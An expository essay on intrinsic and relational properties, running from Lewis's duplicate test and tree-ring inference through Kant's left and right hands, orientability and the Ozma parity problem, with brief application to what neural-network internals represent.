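# Inferring relational properties from intrinsic ones, and represented content from internal states

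## What does it mean to read a relational property off an intrinsic one?

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever surrounds it. A relational, or extrinsic, property is one that a thing has through its relation to things outside it. An iron ball's mass is intrinsic, but its weight is relational because it depends on the pull of whatever planet or moon is nearby. The ball weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, though nothing in the iron has changed.

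Philosophers have long asked how much a thing's intrinsic properties reveal about its relational ones. Kant raised a version of this question using left and right hands, and today it comes up mostly in discussions of minds and machines. A pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network can represent a face, a street or the digit 7. Representing a face seems to be a relation between the pattern and faces. But the pattern is inside a brain or a computer, and some researchers try to work out what such patterns represent by examining only what is inside. Whether that could work even in principle depends on a few distinctions that are easy to confuse.

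### The duplicate test

The philosopher David Lewis gave the usual test in *Extrinsic properties* (1999, first published in 1983). A property of a thing is intrinsic if any perfect duplicate, identical in every internal detail, must share it even in different surroundings. Otherwise the property is extrinsic. Lewis counted shape, charge and internal structure as intrinsic. His extrinsic examples were being a brother, being in debt, being within three miles of Carfax (a crossroads in central Oxford) and, more surprisingly, thinking of Vienna.

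The exact definition, which Sider (1996) defends in *Intrinsic Properties*, is that a property is intrinsic if and only if no two possible duplicates differ over whether they have it. The definition has to cover possible duplicates as well as actual ones. If every duplicate of the iron ball that ever existed happened to lie at sea level on Earth, no two would differ noticeably in weight, and a test limited to actual duplicates would wrongly count weight as intrinsic.

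Lewis acknowledged that this is circular, because duplicates are defined as things with the same intrinsic properties, and intrinsic properties as the ones that duplicates share. In a later book he avoided the circularity by starting from "perfectly natural" properties and relations, roughly the fundamental ones. On this account, two things are duplicates if they share all their perfectly natural properties, and their parts can be paired so that matching parts do too and stand in the same perfectly natural relations to one another.

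Relations among a thing's own parts count as intrinsic to the whole. The distance from thumb to little finger is intrinsic to a hand, for example, because any duplicate of the hand must have the same distance between them. The same goes for the strength of the connection between two units in a network. But being nine centimetres from a little finger is a relational property of the thumb, since the little finger lies outside the thumb. So whether a relation counts as intrinsic depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kant's argument about hands relies on this, and so do the experiments in which researchers try to identify one unit of a network from its relations to the others.

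"Relational" is a slightly imprecise opposite of "intrinsic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the example of having longer legs than arms, which seems to be both relational and intrinsic. Specifying relations "to things outside it" solves most of the problem, but not all of it. A pebble in an otherwise empty universe would have the extrinsic property of not being within a mile of a rhododendron, even though it would not stand in a relation to anything else.

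That oddity doesn't matter for a discussion of hands and brains, but a doubt about shape might. Lewis held that shape is intrinsic, but an object's shape may depend on the curvature of the space it occupies. If it does, the distances among the object's parts may not be intrinsic either. Most writers set this doubt aside and treat shape as intrinsic.

### Two questions in one

To ask whether someone can "read off" a relational property is to ask two things at once, and the answers can come apart.

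One question is whether two things could be exactly alike in their intrinsic properties and still differ in the relational one. If they could not, the intrinsic properties determine the relational one, or, as philosophers say, it supervenes on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same blue rectangle and green swirl as the original, but El Greco did not paint it, and it would sell for much less at auction. The physical make-up of a canvas therefore determines the arrangement of colours on it but not who painted it.

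A thing's intrinsic properties generally don't determine its relational ones, because the duplicate test counts a property as relational if duplicates can differ in it. There are odd exceptions. Being "either made of tin or married" is an extrinsic property, but every duplicate of a piece of tin has it, because every duplicate is made of tin. The live disputes are about whether particular properties are intrinsic or relational, which is why "thinking of Vienna" is the item on Lewis's list that matters most here.

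The other question is whether a person who already knows something about the world can infer the relational property by examining the thing. Very often they can, and tree rings are the standard example. A forester who counts twelve rings on a stump can infer that the tree lived twelve years, and will nearly always be right. The tree's age is still not intrinsic to the stump or determined by its intrinsic properties, because a molecule-for-molecule copy assembled this morning would have the same twelve rings without ever having grown.

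The forester infers years from rings by relying on a regularity about trees in general, which examining this stump alone could not reveal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts, the philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out in 1977 that rings mean years only if conditions were normal. In a bad enough season, a tree may add no ring. A tree can also have an extra ring, because a dry spell in the middle of a growing season can split one year's growth in two. *Statistical age determination of tree rings* has a category of "false" boundaries for such cases.

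Missing rings can be common enough to distort an estimate of age. In *Facilitative Effects of Alnus viridis ssp. fruticosa on Betula nana ssp. exilis*, a study of shrubs in Arctic Alaska, 3.6 to 3.7 per cent of all rings were missing. At that rate, 50 visible rings would represent about 52 growing seasons (50 ÷ 0.964). Someone who knows the local rate can correct the count, but nobody could detect the two-year error from the count alone.

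We can make the same kind of inference from much older evidence, such as footprints. *New footprints from Laetoli (Tanzania) provide evidence for marked body size variation* reports stature estimates for walkers who left tracks in Tanzania 3.66 million years ago. One walker was estimated to be far taller than earlier estimates for *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species to which palaeontologists attribute the first tracks found at Laetoli. The shape of a print doesn't guarantee the stature of a walker, since a carved block pressed into wet ash could have left the same hollow. The estimate is still reasonable, given what anatomists know about feet and bodies and the fact that nobody was carving blocks at the time.

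Conversely, one property can determine another even when a person can't infer the second from the first. The Wiedemann–Franz law ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so it is physically, if not logically, impossible for metals to differ in only one of them. But someone who had never heard of the law could measure one and learn nothing about the other.

### The same ring, three answers

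Inferring a relational property from an intrinsic one depends heavily on background knowledge. Suppose an examiner has a slice of wood with one narrow ring and wants to know whether the year the ring formed was dry. According to *Tree Rings*, a booklet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), trees in arid places grow narrow rings in dry years, while trees at high latitudes or high elevations grow them in cold summers.

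Let the numbers be invented but plausible. Three years in ten are dry. At an arid site, a dry year leaves a narrow ring 80 per cent of the time and any other year does so 10 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause in the light of its effect, compares the two ways in which a narrow ring could have come about:

- a dry year and a narrow ring: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- some other year and a narrow ring: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

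The probability that the year was dry is then 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 per cent. Looking at the ring has raised it from 30 per cent.

Now suppose the tree grew near the Arctic, where summer warmth limits growth and rainfall doesn't affect the ring. Say 30 per cent of rings there are narrow, in dry years and other years alike. The same narrow ring then doesn't change the probability of drought. If the examiner doesn't know where the wood came from and considers the two sites equally likely, the probability falls between the values for the two sites.

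| What the examiner assumes about the site | Narrow ring in a dry year | Narrow ring in another year | Probability of a dry year, given a narrow ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arid | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Near the Arctic | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unknown, even odds | 55% | 20% | 54% |

The wood is identical in all three rows.

Background assumptions can also be wrong. A standard rule holds that trees near the upper treeline respond more to temperature, which would put high mountain wood in the Arctic row, but the rule fails in the Qilian Mountains, on the edge of the Tibetan Plateau. *Climate Control on Tree Growth at the Upper and Lower Treelines* compares juniper from four heights there, between 3,000 and 3,520 metres. The same climatic factor apparently controlled growth at every height, perhaps because the whole slope is so dry. An examiner who knew only that the wood came from high up would have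 picked the wrong row and been fairly confident about it.

### When is a property recoverable?

The same test applies to both questions, determination and inference. A property can be recovered from a description of a thing only if everything that fits the description is alike with respect to that property.

If an intrinsic description is complete, only the thing's possible duplicates fit it, and the test is whether the thing's intrinsic properties determine the relational one. An incomplete description fits more things. A list of all the distances among the parts of a hand, for instance, fits both left and right hands. Background knowledge narrows the range again. For example, all stumps with twelve rings that grew one ring a year took twelve years to grow. On this view, successful inference is recovery of the relational property from a longer description, part of which concerns the world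 outside the thing.

The photograph is a harder case than the stump. Someone has a picture of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It resembles both equally, and knowing more about faces or cameras in general would not rule either out. A single particular fact could settle it, such as that Trudy was abroad the week it was taken. Stampe used the example to argue that the picture is of Judy because of her part in causing it, not because it looks like her.

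Often the candidates disagree, but some interpretations are more probable than others, and then it helps to measure how much uncertainty remains. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Francesco Lässig (2025) does this with conditional entropy, H(I|R), which is the average uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once one knows the representation R. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(I|R) is zero when all candidates with nonzero probability agree, which is the same condition as in the recoverability test.

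In the tree-ring example, the uncertainty about drought is 0.88 bits before anyone looks at the ring. Learning whether the ring is narrow or wide reduces it to 0.53 bits for an examiner who knows the site is arid, and to 0.80 bits for one who doesn't know the site. For wood from the Arctic site, it stays at 0.88 bits.

Lässig acknowledges that his experiments measure something easier than H(I|R). They measure H(I|R,C), where C is the context: the fact that the object is a neural network, the data it learned from, how it is built, and what kind of thing the decoder is meant to find. (A decoder is a procedure that takes internal states and estimates what they represent.) He considers this limitation practical rather than fundamental, since a decoder trained on enough different networks might infer the context from the structure itself. That may be right, but whatever the decoder learned from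 those other networks would also be background knowledge. Any claim to have recovered something "from the inside" therefore needs to state what background knowledge the examiner used. With enough of it, the examiner doesn't need the internal states at all, just as a forester who has a tree's planting and felling records can work out its age without the stump.

### Vehicles and contents

For brains and networks, the relational property of interest is representation. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing, from the content, which is what that state represents, such as a dog's head. On a map, the inked lines are the vehicle.

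In the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher points out that AI researchers tend to use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. In the papers quoted there, a feature is sometimes a detector inside the network and sometimes the curve or dog snout that the detector responds to. To separate the two, the post defines the vehicle as internal to the network and the content as external to it. This is useful for keeping notes straight, but it doesn't settle whether every duplicate of a system must have the same content, which is the point in dispute. Content can concern something outside the system and still be the same for every duplicate.

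In an artificial network, the candidate vehicles are weights and activations. Weights are the lasting strengths of the connections between units, and they are set by training. Activations are the momentary values of the units, which the weights produce from a particular input. Both are intrinsic to the running network, unlike the labels "dog" and "cat" that a programmer attaches to its outputs, or the record of which picture went in when a certain unit became active. A researcher who shows a network a thousand photographs of dogs and notes which units respond has learned something real about those units, but has used information from outside the network to do it.

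Without such a record, the inference can look hopeless. Lässig starts with the example of a string of bits that one program can open as a JPEG image and another as an MP3 recording. He holds that nothing in the string settles which it is. He hopes that a neural network's internal relations, if rich enough, allow far fewer interpretations than a bare string does.

The answer also depends on which property one asks about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a hallucination and an accurate perception could involve exactly the same brain state, so *being a hallucination* is certainly relational. But the two experiences might still present the same scene to the person having them. Whether beliefs are relational is also contested. Sider describes individualism as the doctrine that people with exactly the same intrinsic properties must have the same beliefs, and many philosophers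 think Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth refutes it.

What could someone infer about what a system represents if they knew everything inside it, such as its weights and activations or its neurons and their firing, but nothing outside it? A philosopher will want to know whether a duplicate of the system in another world could represent something else. An experimenter can grant that it could and still ask how good a guess the inside allows, and how much of that guess relied on information from outside the system.

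## How do left and right hands show that internal relations can leave a property open?

The distances between the parts of a left hand can all be the same as those in a right hand, and in 1768 Immanuel Kant based an argument about the nature of space on this fact. His essay appeared in a Königsberg weekly as *Von dem ersten Grunde des Unterschiedes der Gegenden im Raume*. Walford and Meerbote (2014) translate the title as *Concerning the Ultimate Ground of the Differentiation of Directions in Space*.

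In the essay, Kant sided with Newton against Leibniz in an old dispute about space. Newton and his followers held that space is absolute, meaning that it would exist even if all matter vanished. Leibniz and his followers held that space consists only of relations among bodies, such as the distances between them. Kant had defended Leibniz's view in earlier writings, but he now thought that a pair of hands refuted it.

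### Kant's argument of 1768

Kant began by distinguishing how the parts of any extended object lie relative to one another from the direction in which the whole arrangement faces. We can learn how the parts lie from the object itself, but Kant thought the direction involved the space outside it.

Some of his examples are practical. Even with the most exact star chart, someone who knows where north is could not work out on which side the sun will rise unless they also knew how the chart should lie relative to their hands. A page of writing becomes unrecognisable in mirror image, though every letter keeps its place relative to the others. Hops wind around their poles in one direction and beans in the other.

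The target was partly a definition. As Severo (2005), in *Three Remarks on the Interpretation of Kant on Incongruent Counterparts*, recounts, Leibniz called things similar if nobody could tell them apart by observing each separately. Size was different, because comparing sizes requires bringing the things together or using a measure. It would be natural to expect that two things both similar and equal in size could take each other's place. Kant's argument starts from a case where they can't:

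1. A right hand and a left hand can be equal in size and alike in their proportions and in how their parts lie relative to one another. A complete description of one hand in these respects is also true of the other.
2. Even so, neither hand can fill the space that the other fills. However one turns a right hand, the surface that encloses it will not enclose a left hand. Kant called such a pair incongruent counterparts.
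3. The hands therefore differ, and the difference does not lie in the relations among their parts, because those are the same.
4. If space were only relations among bodies, a hand alone in the universe would be neither right nor left, because it would have no relations except those among its own parts.
5. But a hand must be one or the other, even if it was created before anything else existed.
6. So what makes a hand right or left is its relation to absolute space.

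The argument uses a solitary hand to rule out the alternative that a hand is left or right because of how it compares with other bodies. With no other bodies around, the hand can be related only to space. Kant supported the fifth step by arguing that a hand that is neither right nor left would fit on either side of a human body, which is impossible.

The geometry in the first three steps is sound for ordinary hands, ignoring scars and warts. The rest of the argument is much more doubtful, and most philosophers now think that someone who agrees with Leibniz can answer it. Kant also left the crucial relation rather mysterious. Huggett (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There*, complains that Kant never described it geometrically and admitted that nobody could perceive it directly. Rukgaber (2016), in *The Asymmetry of Space*, tries to rescue the argument by proposing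 that Kant thought of space as having forces and a built-in directional asymmetry, which a hand could match or fail to match.

### The same hands in 1770, 1783 and 1786

Kant soon gave up absolute space. In *The Form and Principles of the Sensible and Intelligible World* (1770), he called the idea of space as an infinite container a fable, though he thought Leibniz's view was worse. He still used the example of hands, but now to support a claim about knowledge. He argued that no description in general concepts can capture the difference between a hand and its counterpart, and that we grasp it only by "pure intuition", a direct awareness of space that doesn't come from sensation. He now held that space itself comes from the nature of the mind.

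Kant took this argument further in the *Prolegomena* of 1783, in a passage that Open Textbooks' *Section Thirteen* (2015) reprints. If two things are alike in everything we can know about each by itself, we should be able to swap them without noticing a difference. But a hand can't take the place of its mirror image. Kant thought this would be inexplicable if hands in space were things in themselves. He concluded that they are appearances, and that space is the form in which we perceive outer things. On this view, any part of space is possible only through its relation to the whole.

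In a 1786 essay on orienting oneself in thinking, Kant returned to the "feeling" of right and left that he had mentioned in 1768. Severo takes this feeling to be a difference in sensation between the two sides of the body, such as the greater strength of most people's right hands, rather than a feeling of shape.

Kant therefore drew at least two incompatible conclusions about space from the example of left and right hands. Though he changed his mind about space, he kept the claim that a description of how a hand's parts are related does not determine whether it is a left or a right hand. That claim is easy to check with numbers.

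### Six distances and one missing sign

Four points are enough. Put one at a corner and the other three along perpendicular edges, at distances of 1, 2 and 3:

- O = (0, 0, 0)
- A = (1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 2, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 3)

The mirror set has O, A and B in the same places, but C is at (0, 0, −3), as far below the floor as it was above it. Kant described making a mirror-image hand in the same way, by drawing a perpendicular line from every point of the hand to a flat board and extending each line the same distance behind the board.

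A, B and C are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from O. By Pythagoras's theorem, A and B are √5 apart, A and C are √10 apart, and B and C are √13 apart. Moving C below the floor changes none of these distances, because its height enters the calculation only as a square, and (−3)² equals 3².

The two sets do differ in their determinant, a number calculated from the coordinates of A, B and C. Its size is six times the volume of the solid whose corners are the four points, and reflection reverses its sign. Here it is the product of the three non-zero coordinates, which is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 for the original set and 1 × 2 × (−3) = −6 for the mirror set.

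How much of this could someone work out from the distances alone? They could get the angles between the edges at O, because the dot product of the arrows from O to any two points depends only on distances:

a · b = (|a|² + |b|² − |a − b|²) ÷ 2

For A and B this gives (1 + 4 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0, so A and B meet at a right angle. The other two pairs also give 0. A table of all these products, including each arrow's product with itself, has a determinant equal to the square of the determinant of the points. Here the table's determinant is 1 × 4 × 9 = 36, so the determinant of the points is either 6 or −6, and no further calculation with the distances can show which.

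The distances thus fix the size and shape of the solid, except that they don't distinguish it from its mirror image. The same is true for any number of points, including all the points of a hand. If both versions were equally likely to begin with, the list of distances leaves one bit of uncertainty.

The sign of the determinant depends on the axes, so a positive sign does not by itself mean "right-handed". Swapping the names of the first and second axes changes A to (0, 1, 0) and B to (2, 0, 0). The determinant of the original set is now −6 and that of the mirror set is 6, though the points have not moved. Three axes are themselves a handed arrangement, and people usually show which arrangement they mean by pointing with the thumb and first two fingers of the right hand. Using the sign to define "right-handed" would then be circular, because the choice of axes already relies on a right hand.

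Once both sets are on the same axes, the determinant can show that they are of opposite hands. Severo reports that many critics have used this kind of mathematics against Kant's 1770 claim, since it distinguishes the two without appeal to intuition. He compares it to describing red and blue light by their wavelengths. Someone who had only those descriptions could tell the colours apart but would not know what either looks like.

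### Which point is which, and which way round

If someone removes the labels O, A, B and C, we can easily tell from the distances which point is which, because no two points have the same distances to the others.

| Point | Distances to the other three points |
|---|---|
| O | 1, 2, 3 |
| A | 1, √5, √10 |
| B | 2, √5, √13 |
| C | 3, √10, √13 |

There are 24 ways to assign four labels to four points, and only one of them agrees with the table. Mathematicians call a relabelling that leaves every relation unchanged a symmetry, or automorphism, of the structure. This structure's only symmetry is the trivial one, which leaves every label where it is, so each point has a unique role that an examiner can identify from the internal relations alone. Similarly, someone with the full list of distances within a hand could find the tip of the thumb and the first knuckle of the little finger, but could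 not tell whether the hand was left or right.

The roles also explain why the original set can't be turned to match its mirror image. A rigid movement keeps all distances the same, so it would have to take each point to the point with the same row in the table. O, A and B would therefore end up where they started. Because these three points are not in a line, C would end up where it started too, which is above the floor, while its mirror image is below.

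Whether distances distinguish an object's corners doesn't determine whether the object is handed. In a box measuring 1 by 2 by 3, we can choose four corners so that no two are joined by an edge. Each chosen corner is √5, √10 and √13 from the other three, so the distances don't distinguish them. But the solid with these four corners is handed, because no rotation turns it into its mirror image, the solid formed by the box's other four corners. A flat triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 isn't handed, because we can turn it over, even though each of its corners has a different pair of distances to the other two.

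Identifying a unit in a network from its relations to the other units is like identifying the thumb from its relations to the other parts of a hand. Even if a researcher can do this, those relations may not settle a question about the whole network that is analogous to whether the hand is left or right.

### What a builder could make from the list

Huggett separates three facts about a handed object: that it is handed, whether it is left- or right-handed, and that an object of the same size and shape but opposite handedness exists or could exist. The list of distances accounts for some of these facts better than others.

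The distances between an object's parts do settle whether it is handed, at least in ordinary three-dimensional space. They fix its shape up to reflection, and a shape is handed only if its mirror image is too. The usual test is to look for a plane that divides the object into two mirror-image halves. If there is one, the object isn't handed. Huggett's example is Homer Simpson's hand, which is drawn with too little detail to distinguish the palm from the back.

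An object can lack such a plane without being handed, so Kant and Huggett go slightly too far in treating everything without one as handed. Severo's counterexample is a rectangular sheet of paper with one corner folded straight up and the diagonally opposite corner folded straight down. No plane divides it into mirror-image halves, yet it can be turned to match its own reflection. It is safer to test directly whether any rigid movement brings the object onto its mirror image. For the four points above, the table showed that none does.

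The list is also enough to determine whether a counterpart could exist, since anyone who knows a shape can construct its reflection. But whether a counterpart actually exists depends on the object's surroundings. If a person loses their left hand, the internal distances of their right hand stay the same.

The internal relations leave open whether a hand is left or right. In Huggett's example, a builder is given a list of all the relations among the parts of a hand and asked to make an object that fits it. The builder could make a left hand or a right hand, and either would fit. For the four points, the builder needs six rods, of lengths 1, 2, 3, √5, √10 and √13. Three of them form a triangle with corners O, A and B. The other three meet at C, and the builder has to choose whether to put C above or below the triangle.

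Background knowledge can still make one choice much more likely to be right. It gives little help to a builder who has the measurements of a human hand, because most people have both a left and a right. It helps more with a snail shell. Kant noted that nearly all snails coil in the same direction, with only about three kinds as exceptions, so a builder who knew this could choose the usual direction and nearly always be right. But a rare shell that coiled the other way could have exactly the same measurements, and the builder would get it wrong.

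## Is handedness a relational property, and could it be told from a single hand?

A list of the distances within a hand fits a left hand and a right hand equally well, so someone building a hand from the list would have to choose between them. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would make one choice correct. Relationists, who share Leibniz's view of space, think a hand is left or right because of how it compares with other handed things. Graham Nerlich thinks handedness depends on the shape of space as a whole. Josh Parsons thinks being left is intrinsic to the hand, though it can't be worked out from the distances.

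If distances are the only fundamental relations among the parts of a hand, then on Lewis's account a hand and its exact mirror image are duplicates, because we can pair their parts so that all the distances match. Being a left hand would then be extrinsic, which favors the relationists, since one duplicate could be a left hand and the other a right hand. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to find another fundamental property or relation that reflection changes.

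### Sorting hands by what fits

Huggett defends a version of relationism he calls the fitting account. Two hands are congruent if some rigid movement would bring one exactly into the place of the other. In a universe that contains only hands, all of the same size and shape except that some are mirror images of others, congruence sorts the hands into two groups. Each hand is congruent with every hand in its own group and with none in the other. According to the fitting account, there is nothing more to know about their handedness. Which group is called "left" is a convention.

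Hands differ in size, and gloves and screws are handed too, so Huggett has to say when things of different sizes and kinds match. A small hand matches a large one if enlarging it would make them congruent. A hand matches a glove if it fits inside without badly stretching the glove. A hand matches a screw if turning the screw the way the curled fingers point moves it in the direction of the thumb. People could equally well have adopted the opposite rule for screws. If they found heaps of irregular rocks in two mirror-image forms, they would have to decide arbitrarily which form to class with right hands. Huggett concludes that we have no general idea of "same handedness" apart from particular kinds of object, and that we extend the idea to each new kind by comparing that kind with the old ones.

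On this account, a hand alone in the universe is neither left nor right. It has the same handedness as itself, and there is no other hand for it to be opposite to. We can't ask whether it would match a hand in our universe, because distance isn't defined between objects in different possible universes and no movement leads from one to the other. Kant thought there were two possible universes with a single hand, one left and one right, but Huggett thinks there is only one.

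Kant thought it absurd that a lone hand could be neither left nor right, because if a human body then appeared, the hand would have to fit one side of it and not the other. Huggett replies that if the body is perfectly symmetrical, the lone hand will match one of its two hands, but there is no further fact about which one, because nothing else distinguishes them. If the body has a wedding ring on one hand, nothing about the lone hand determines whether it will match the hand with the ring or the bare one. But nothing about the lone hand determines how far away the body will appear, either, and nobody infers from this that the hand had a hidden property of "far apartness". If two objects can be a certain distance apart without either one determining that distance by itself, they can also match or fail to match without either one determining which.

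Absolute space wouldn't remove the indeterminacy. Suppose each region of space has its own identity, so that the lone hand could match or fail to match a particular hand-shaped region. There would still be two ways to put the body with the ring into that space. Hoefer (2000), in *Kant's hands and Earman's pions*, objects that an account that gives regions such identities assumes a great deal, yet explains no more than the relationist's does. Sklar (1991), in *Incongruous Counterparts, Intrinsic Features and the Substantiviality of Space*, reports that Peter Remnant and John Earman had found Kant's argument incoherent. Sklar holds that handedness adds nothing to the best standard arguments against relationism, in which it doesn't appear.

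### A flat F and a long way round

The fitting account is more vulnerable because it depends on movements that nobody ever makes. On this account, two hands are incongruent if no rigid movement would bring them together. Huggett acknowledges this dependence and says his definition closely follows one by Carolyn Brighouse, who also relied on possible movements. But which movements are possible depends on what space is like. Nerlich pressed this point in a 1973 paper, reprinted in a later anthology as Nerlich (1991), *Hands, Knees, and Absolute Space*.

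If a paper letter F lies on a table beside its mirror image, sliding and turning it on the table will never make it cover the image, but picking it up and turning it over will let it. The F is therefore handed in two dimensions but not in three, although the F itself hasn't changed. In *Enantiomorphy and Time*, Romeyn (2005) accordingly defines an object as handed only relative to a space.

A hand would lose its handedness in the same way if there were a fourth dimension to turn it through. The four points of the previous section show how. Give each a fourth coordinate of 0, keep O, A and B still, and swing C through half a circle:

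C(θ) = (0, 0, 3 cos θ, 3 sin θ)

C starts at (0, 0, 3, 0), passes through (0, 0, 0, 3) and ends at (0, 0, −3, 0), the mirror image of its starting point. It stays at distances of 3, √10 and √13 from the other three points throughout, so the movement is rigid.

Whether a shape can be moved onto its mirror image depends on the overall shape of the space as well as its number of dimensions. A Möbius strip is made by giving a long strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. If the paper is treated as having no thickness, ink on one side is also on the other. An F that slides once around the strip then comes back as a mirror-image F, without leaving the surface and with all its internal distances the same. On an ordinary, untwisted loop, it would come back unchanged. Mathematicians call the ordinary loop orientable and the Möbius strip non-orientable. In an orientable space, one could put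 a small hand at every point so that neighbouring hands always matched, but on a Möbius strip there would always be a mismatch somewhere.

A three-dimensional space could have a similar twist. Parsons imagines Buck Rogers taking a long flight through such a space and coming home to find everything on Earth apparently replaced by its mirror image. His right hand would now match everyone else's left.

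Nerlich (2009), in *Incongruent counterparts and the reality of space*, holds that left and right hands share all their intrinsic properties and that handedness is based on the orientable structure of space. On his view, a lone hand is handed because its space is orientable and has no more than three dimensions. This goes further than the builder's problem, where the distances at least settled that the object was handed, but only because we assumed ordinary space.

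That explains why a lone hand is handed, but not why it is a left hand rather than a right one. An orientable space allows both kinds and doesn't single out either. For the lone hand to be a left one, space would also need an orientation, an actual choice of one handedness at every point. Huggett sees little reason to add one just to answer Kant.

Nerlich's argument is still a problem for relationists. If only scattered bodies exist, there seem to be too few points to make space orientable or non-orientable. Huggett replies that relationists can use an abstract mathematical space to specify which arrangements of bodies are possible, without believing that physical space is a thing. He admits that this needs a justification, and thinks nobody has yet given Nerlich a completely satisfactory answer.

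Someone interested in hands and gloves could concede less. Romeyn mentions that one could ignore any journey whose path can't shrink to a point, such as a trip all the way around a Möbius strip. Hands in a twisted space would then still count as handed, because no short movement turns one into the other. Handedness would still depend on the number of dimensions. Whether our own space is twisted is partly a question for physics, and Bielinska and Read survey possible ways to test it.

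### What it costs to keep handedness in the hand

Many people would say that a left hand has a different shape from a right hand, and that shape is an intrinsic property. Parsons (2007), in *The shapes of incongruent counterparts*, defends this view and acknowledges its drawbacks.

He begins with an objection based on non-orientable, or twisted, spaces, where a long enough journey would turn my left hand into a match for my right. The journey is rigid, so it doesn't change the hand's shape, and the two hands must have had the same shape from the start. My hands could look just the same in an orientable space. The two spaces differ only in their overall structure, perhaps billions of miles away, so my left hand should have the same shape in both, and so should my right. Since the two hands have the same shape as each other in the twisted space, they must also have the same shape as each other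 in the orientable one.

Parsons avoids this conclusion by denying that each hand has the same shape in both spaces. He says a hand can have one of three shapes: left, right, or a "non-orientable" shape that is neither. On his view, all hands in the twisted space have the third shape.

Parsons isn't sure whether to say that a hand of the third shape could exist alongside an ordinary left hand. If it couldn't, the shape of one object would restrict the shapes of all the others, which is strange for an intrinsic property. If it could, two gloves on a table might look identical and fit only left hands. The only difference would be that one of them would come back from a certain long voyage fitting right hands.

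Parsons also considers what would happen if God put a twist into a distant part of space. On Parsons's view, every glove on Earth would change shape at that moment. He accepts this, and says it would be a miracle happening everywhere at once rather than one region acting on another from afar.

His position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has only the hand. Nobody could tell the two gloves apart by measuring them, however precisely, so the property would be intrinsic but impossible to infer from an examination. A simpler version of the view, that all left hands share a basic property that right hands lack and that geometry doesn't describe, has a similar problem. Dasgupta (2020), in *How to Be a Relationalist*, objects that everything would look, smell and taste the same if all left-handed things had been right-handed and vice versa. Observation therefore gives us no reason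 to think that left hands, rather than right hands, have the property.

### Left by telephone

In 1964 the science writer Martin Gardner posed a puzzle about what a description can convey. Suppose we are exchanging radio pulses with a civilisation in another galaxy, whose location we don't know, and we share a language for numbers, distances and physics. Can we explain what "left" means? A 1991 anthology includes Gardner's discussion as *The Ozma Problem and the Fall of Parity*. According to Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II*, Richard Feynman put a similar puzzle to students at Cornell in 1964, with a Martian on the telephone. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett published a paper on the difference between right and left in 1970.

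The obvious idea is to send a picture. An F fits on a grid three squares wide and five high, with 1 for a black square and 0 for a white one:

111 100 110 100 100

The listener works out that fifteen digits make five rows of three, and begins at the top. But they don't know which side to start each row from. They get an F if they start from the left and its mirror image if they start from the right. We can't tell them which side to use, because the difference between left and right is what we are trying to explain.

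Longer messages don't help if they describe only distances and mirror-symmetric laws, meaning laws that allow the mirror image of every process they allow. Everything in such a message is equally true of our surroundings and of their mirror image. Two opposite interpretations of "left" therefore fit the message, so "left" isn't recoverable from it by the opening section's test.

A shared object would solve the problem. If we and our listeners could see the same lopsided galaxy, we could describe it and say which side we call left. Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* considers DNA, whose double helix ordinarily twists like a right-handed screw. But the listeners' DNA, if they have any, might twist the other way. We would be assuming that their biology matched ours, just as the builder of a snail shell assumed that the shell coiled in the usual direction.

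### A decay that prefers one side

In 1957 physicists discovered that not all laws are mirror-symmetric. The exception is the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. Saunders (2007), in *Mirroring as an A Priori Symmetry*, follows Earman in describing an experiment of that year by Crawford and colleagues, which has two stages:

1. A negative pion, a short-lived particle, hits a proton. At certain energies, two electrically neutral particles come out, a hyperon and a kaon. Their paths lie in a plane.
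2. The hyperon soon decays into a proton and another negative pion, which generally leave that plane on opposite sides.

Reflecting the process in the plane would leave the first stage unchanged but put the last pion on the other side. If the laws were mirror-symmetric, the pion would come out equally often on each side. Crawford and colleagues found that it came out on one side much more often.

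We can describe the result with a single number. Let **p** be the momentum of the incoming pion, **h** that of the hyperon and **q** that of the final pion. The number is

(**p** × **h**) · **q**

The cross product **p** × **h** is an arrow at right angles to the plane, and the whole expression is positive if the final pion leaves on the side the arrow points to. With invented values of **p** = (1, 0, 0), **h** = (1, 1, 0) and **q** = (1, 1, 1), the arrow is (0, 0, 1) and the expression equals 1. Reflecting the decay in the plane changes **q** to (1, 1, −1) and the expression to −1. In the experiment, positive values were much more common than negative ones.

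We couldn't just send the word "positive", because people fix the direction of the arrow with a rule about the right hand. But we could ask the listener to repeat the experiment many times and note the side of the plane on which more of the final pions come out. Then they should stand with their head on that side, facing the way the incoming pion was travelling. The hyperon goes off to one side of them, and that side is the one we call left. (This assumes they use matter. With the corresponding antimatter particles, the preference would be reversed.)

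This lets the listener identify "left" without any object that both sides can see. They still have to do an experiment, and the laws of physics have to be the same in their galaxy as in ours. Saunders thinks we can rely more on description. The weak force gives some molecules slightly different energies from their mirror images. By the estimates he cites, the difference can be less than a billionth of a billionth of an electronvolt. We could tell the listener that a normal human heart is on the same side as the hand that matches the lower-energy form of such a molecule. If they knew the physics, Saunders argues, they would then know what "left" means. They would still have to look to find out which of their own limbs matches that form, as we had to with our hands.

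### Does space need a handedness of its own?

Earman argued in 1989 that these decays refute relationism. He reasoned that if left-handed and right-handed processes behave differently, the laws must refer to a real difference between left and right, which relationists deny.

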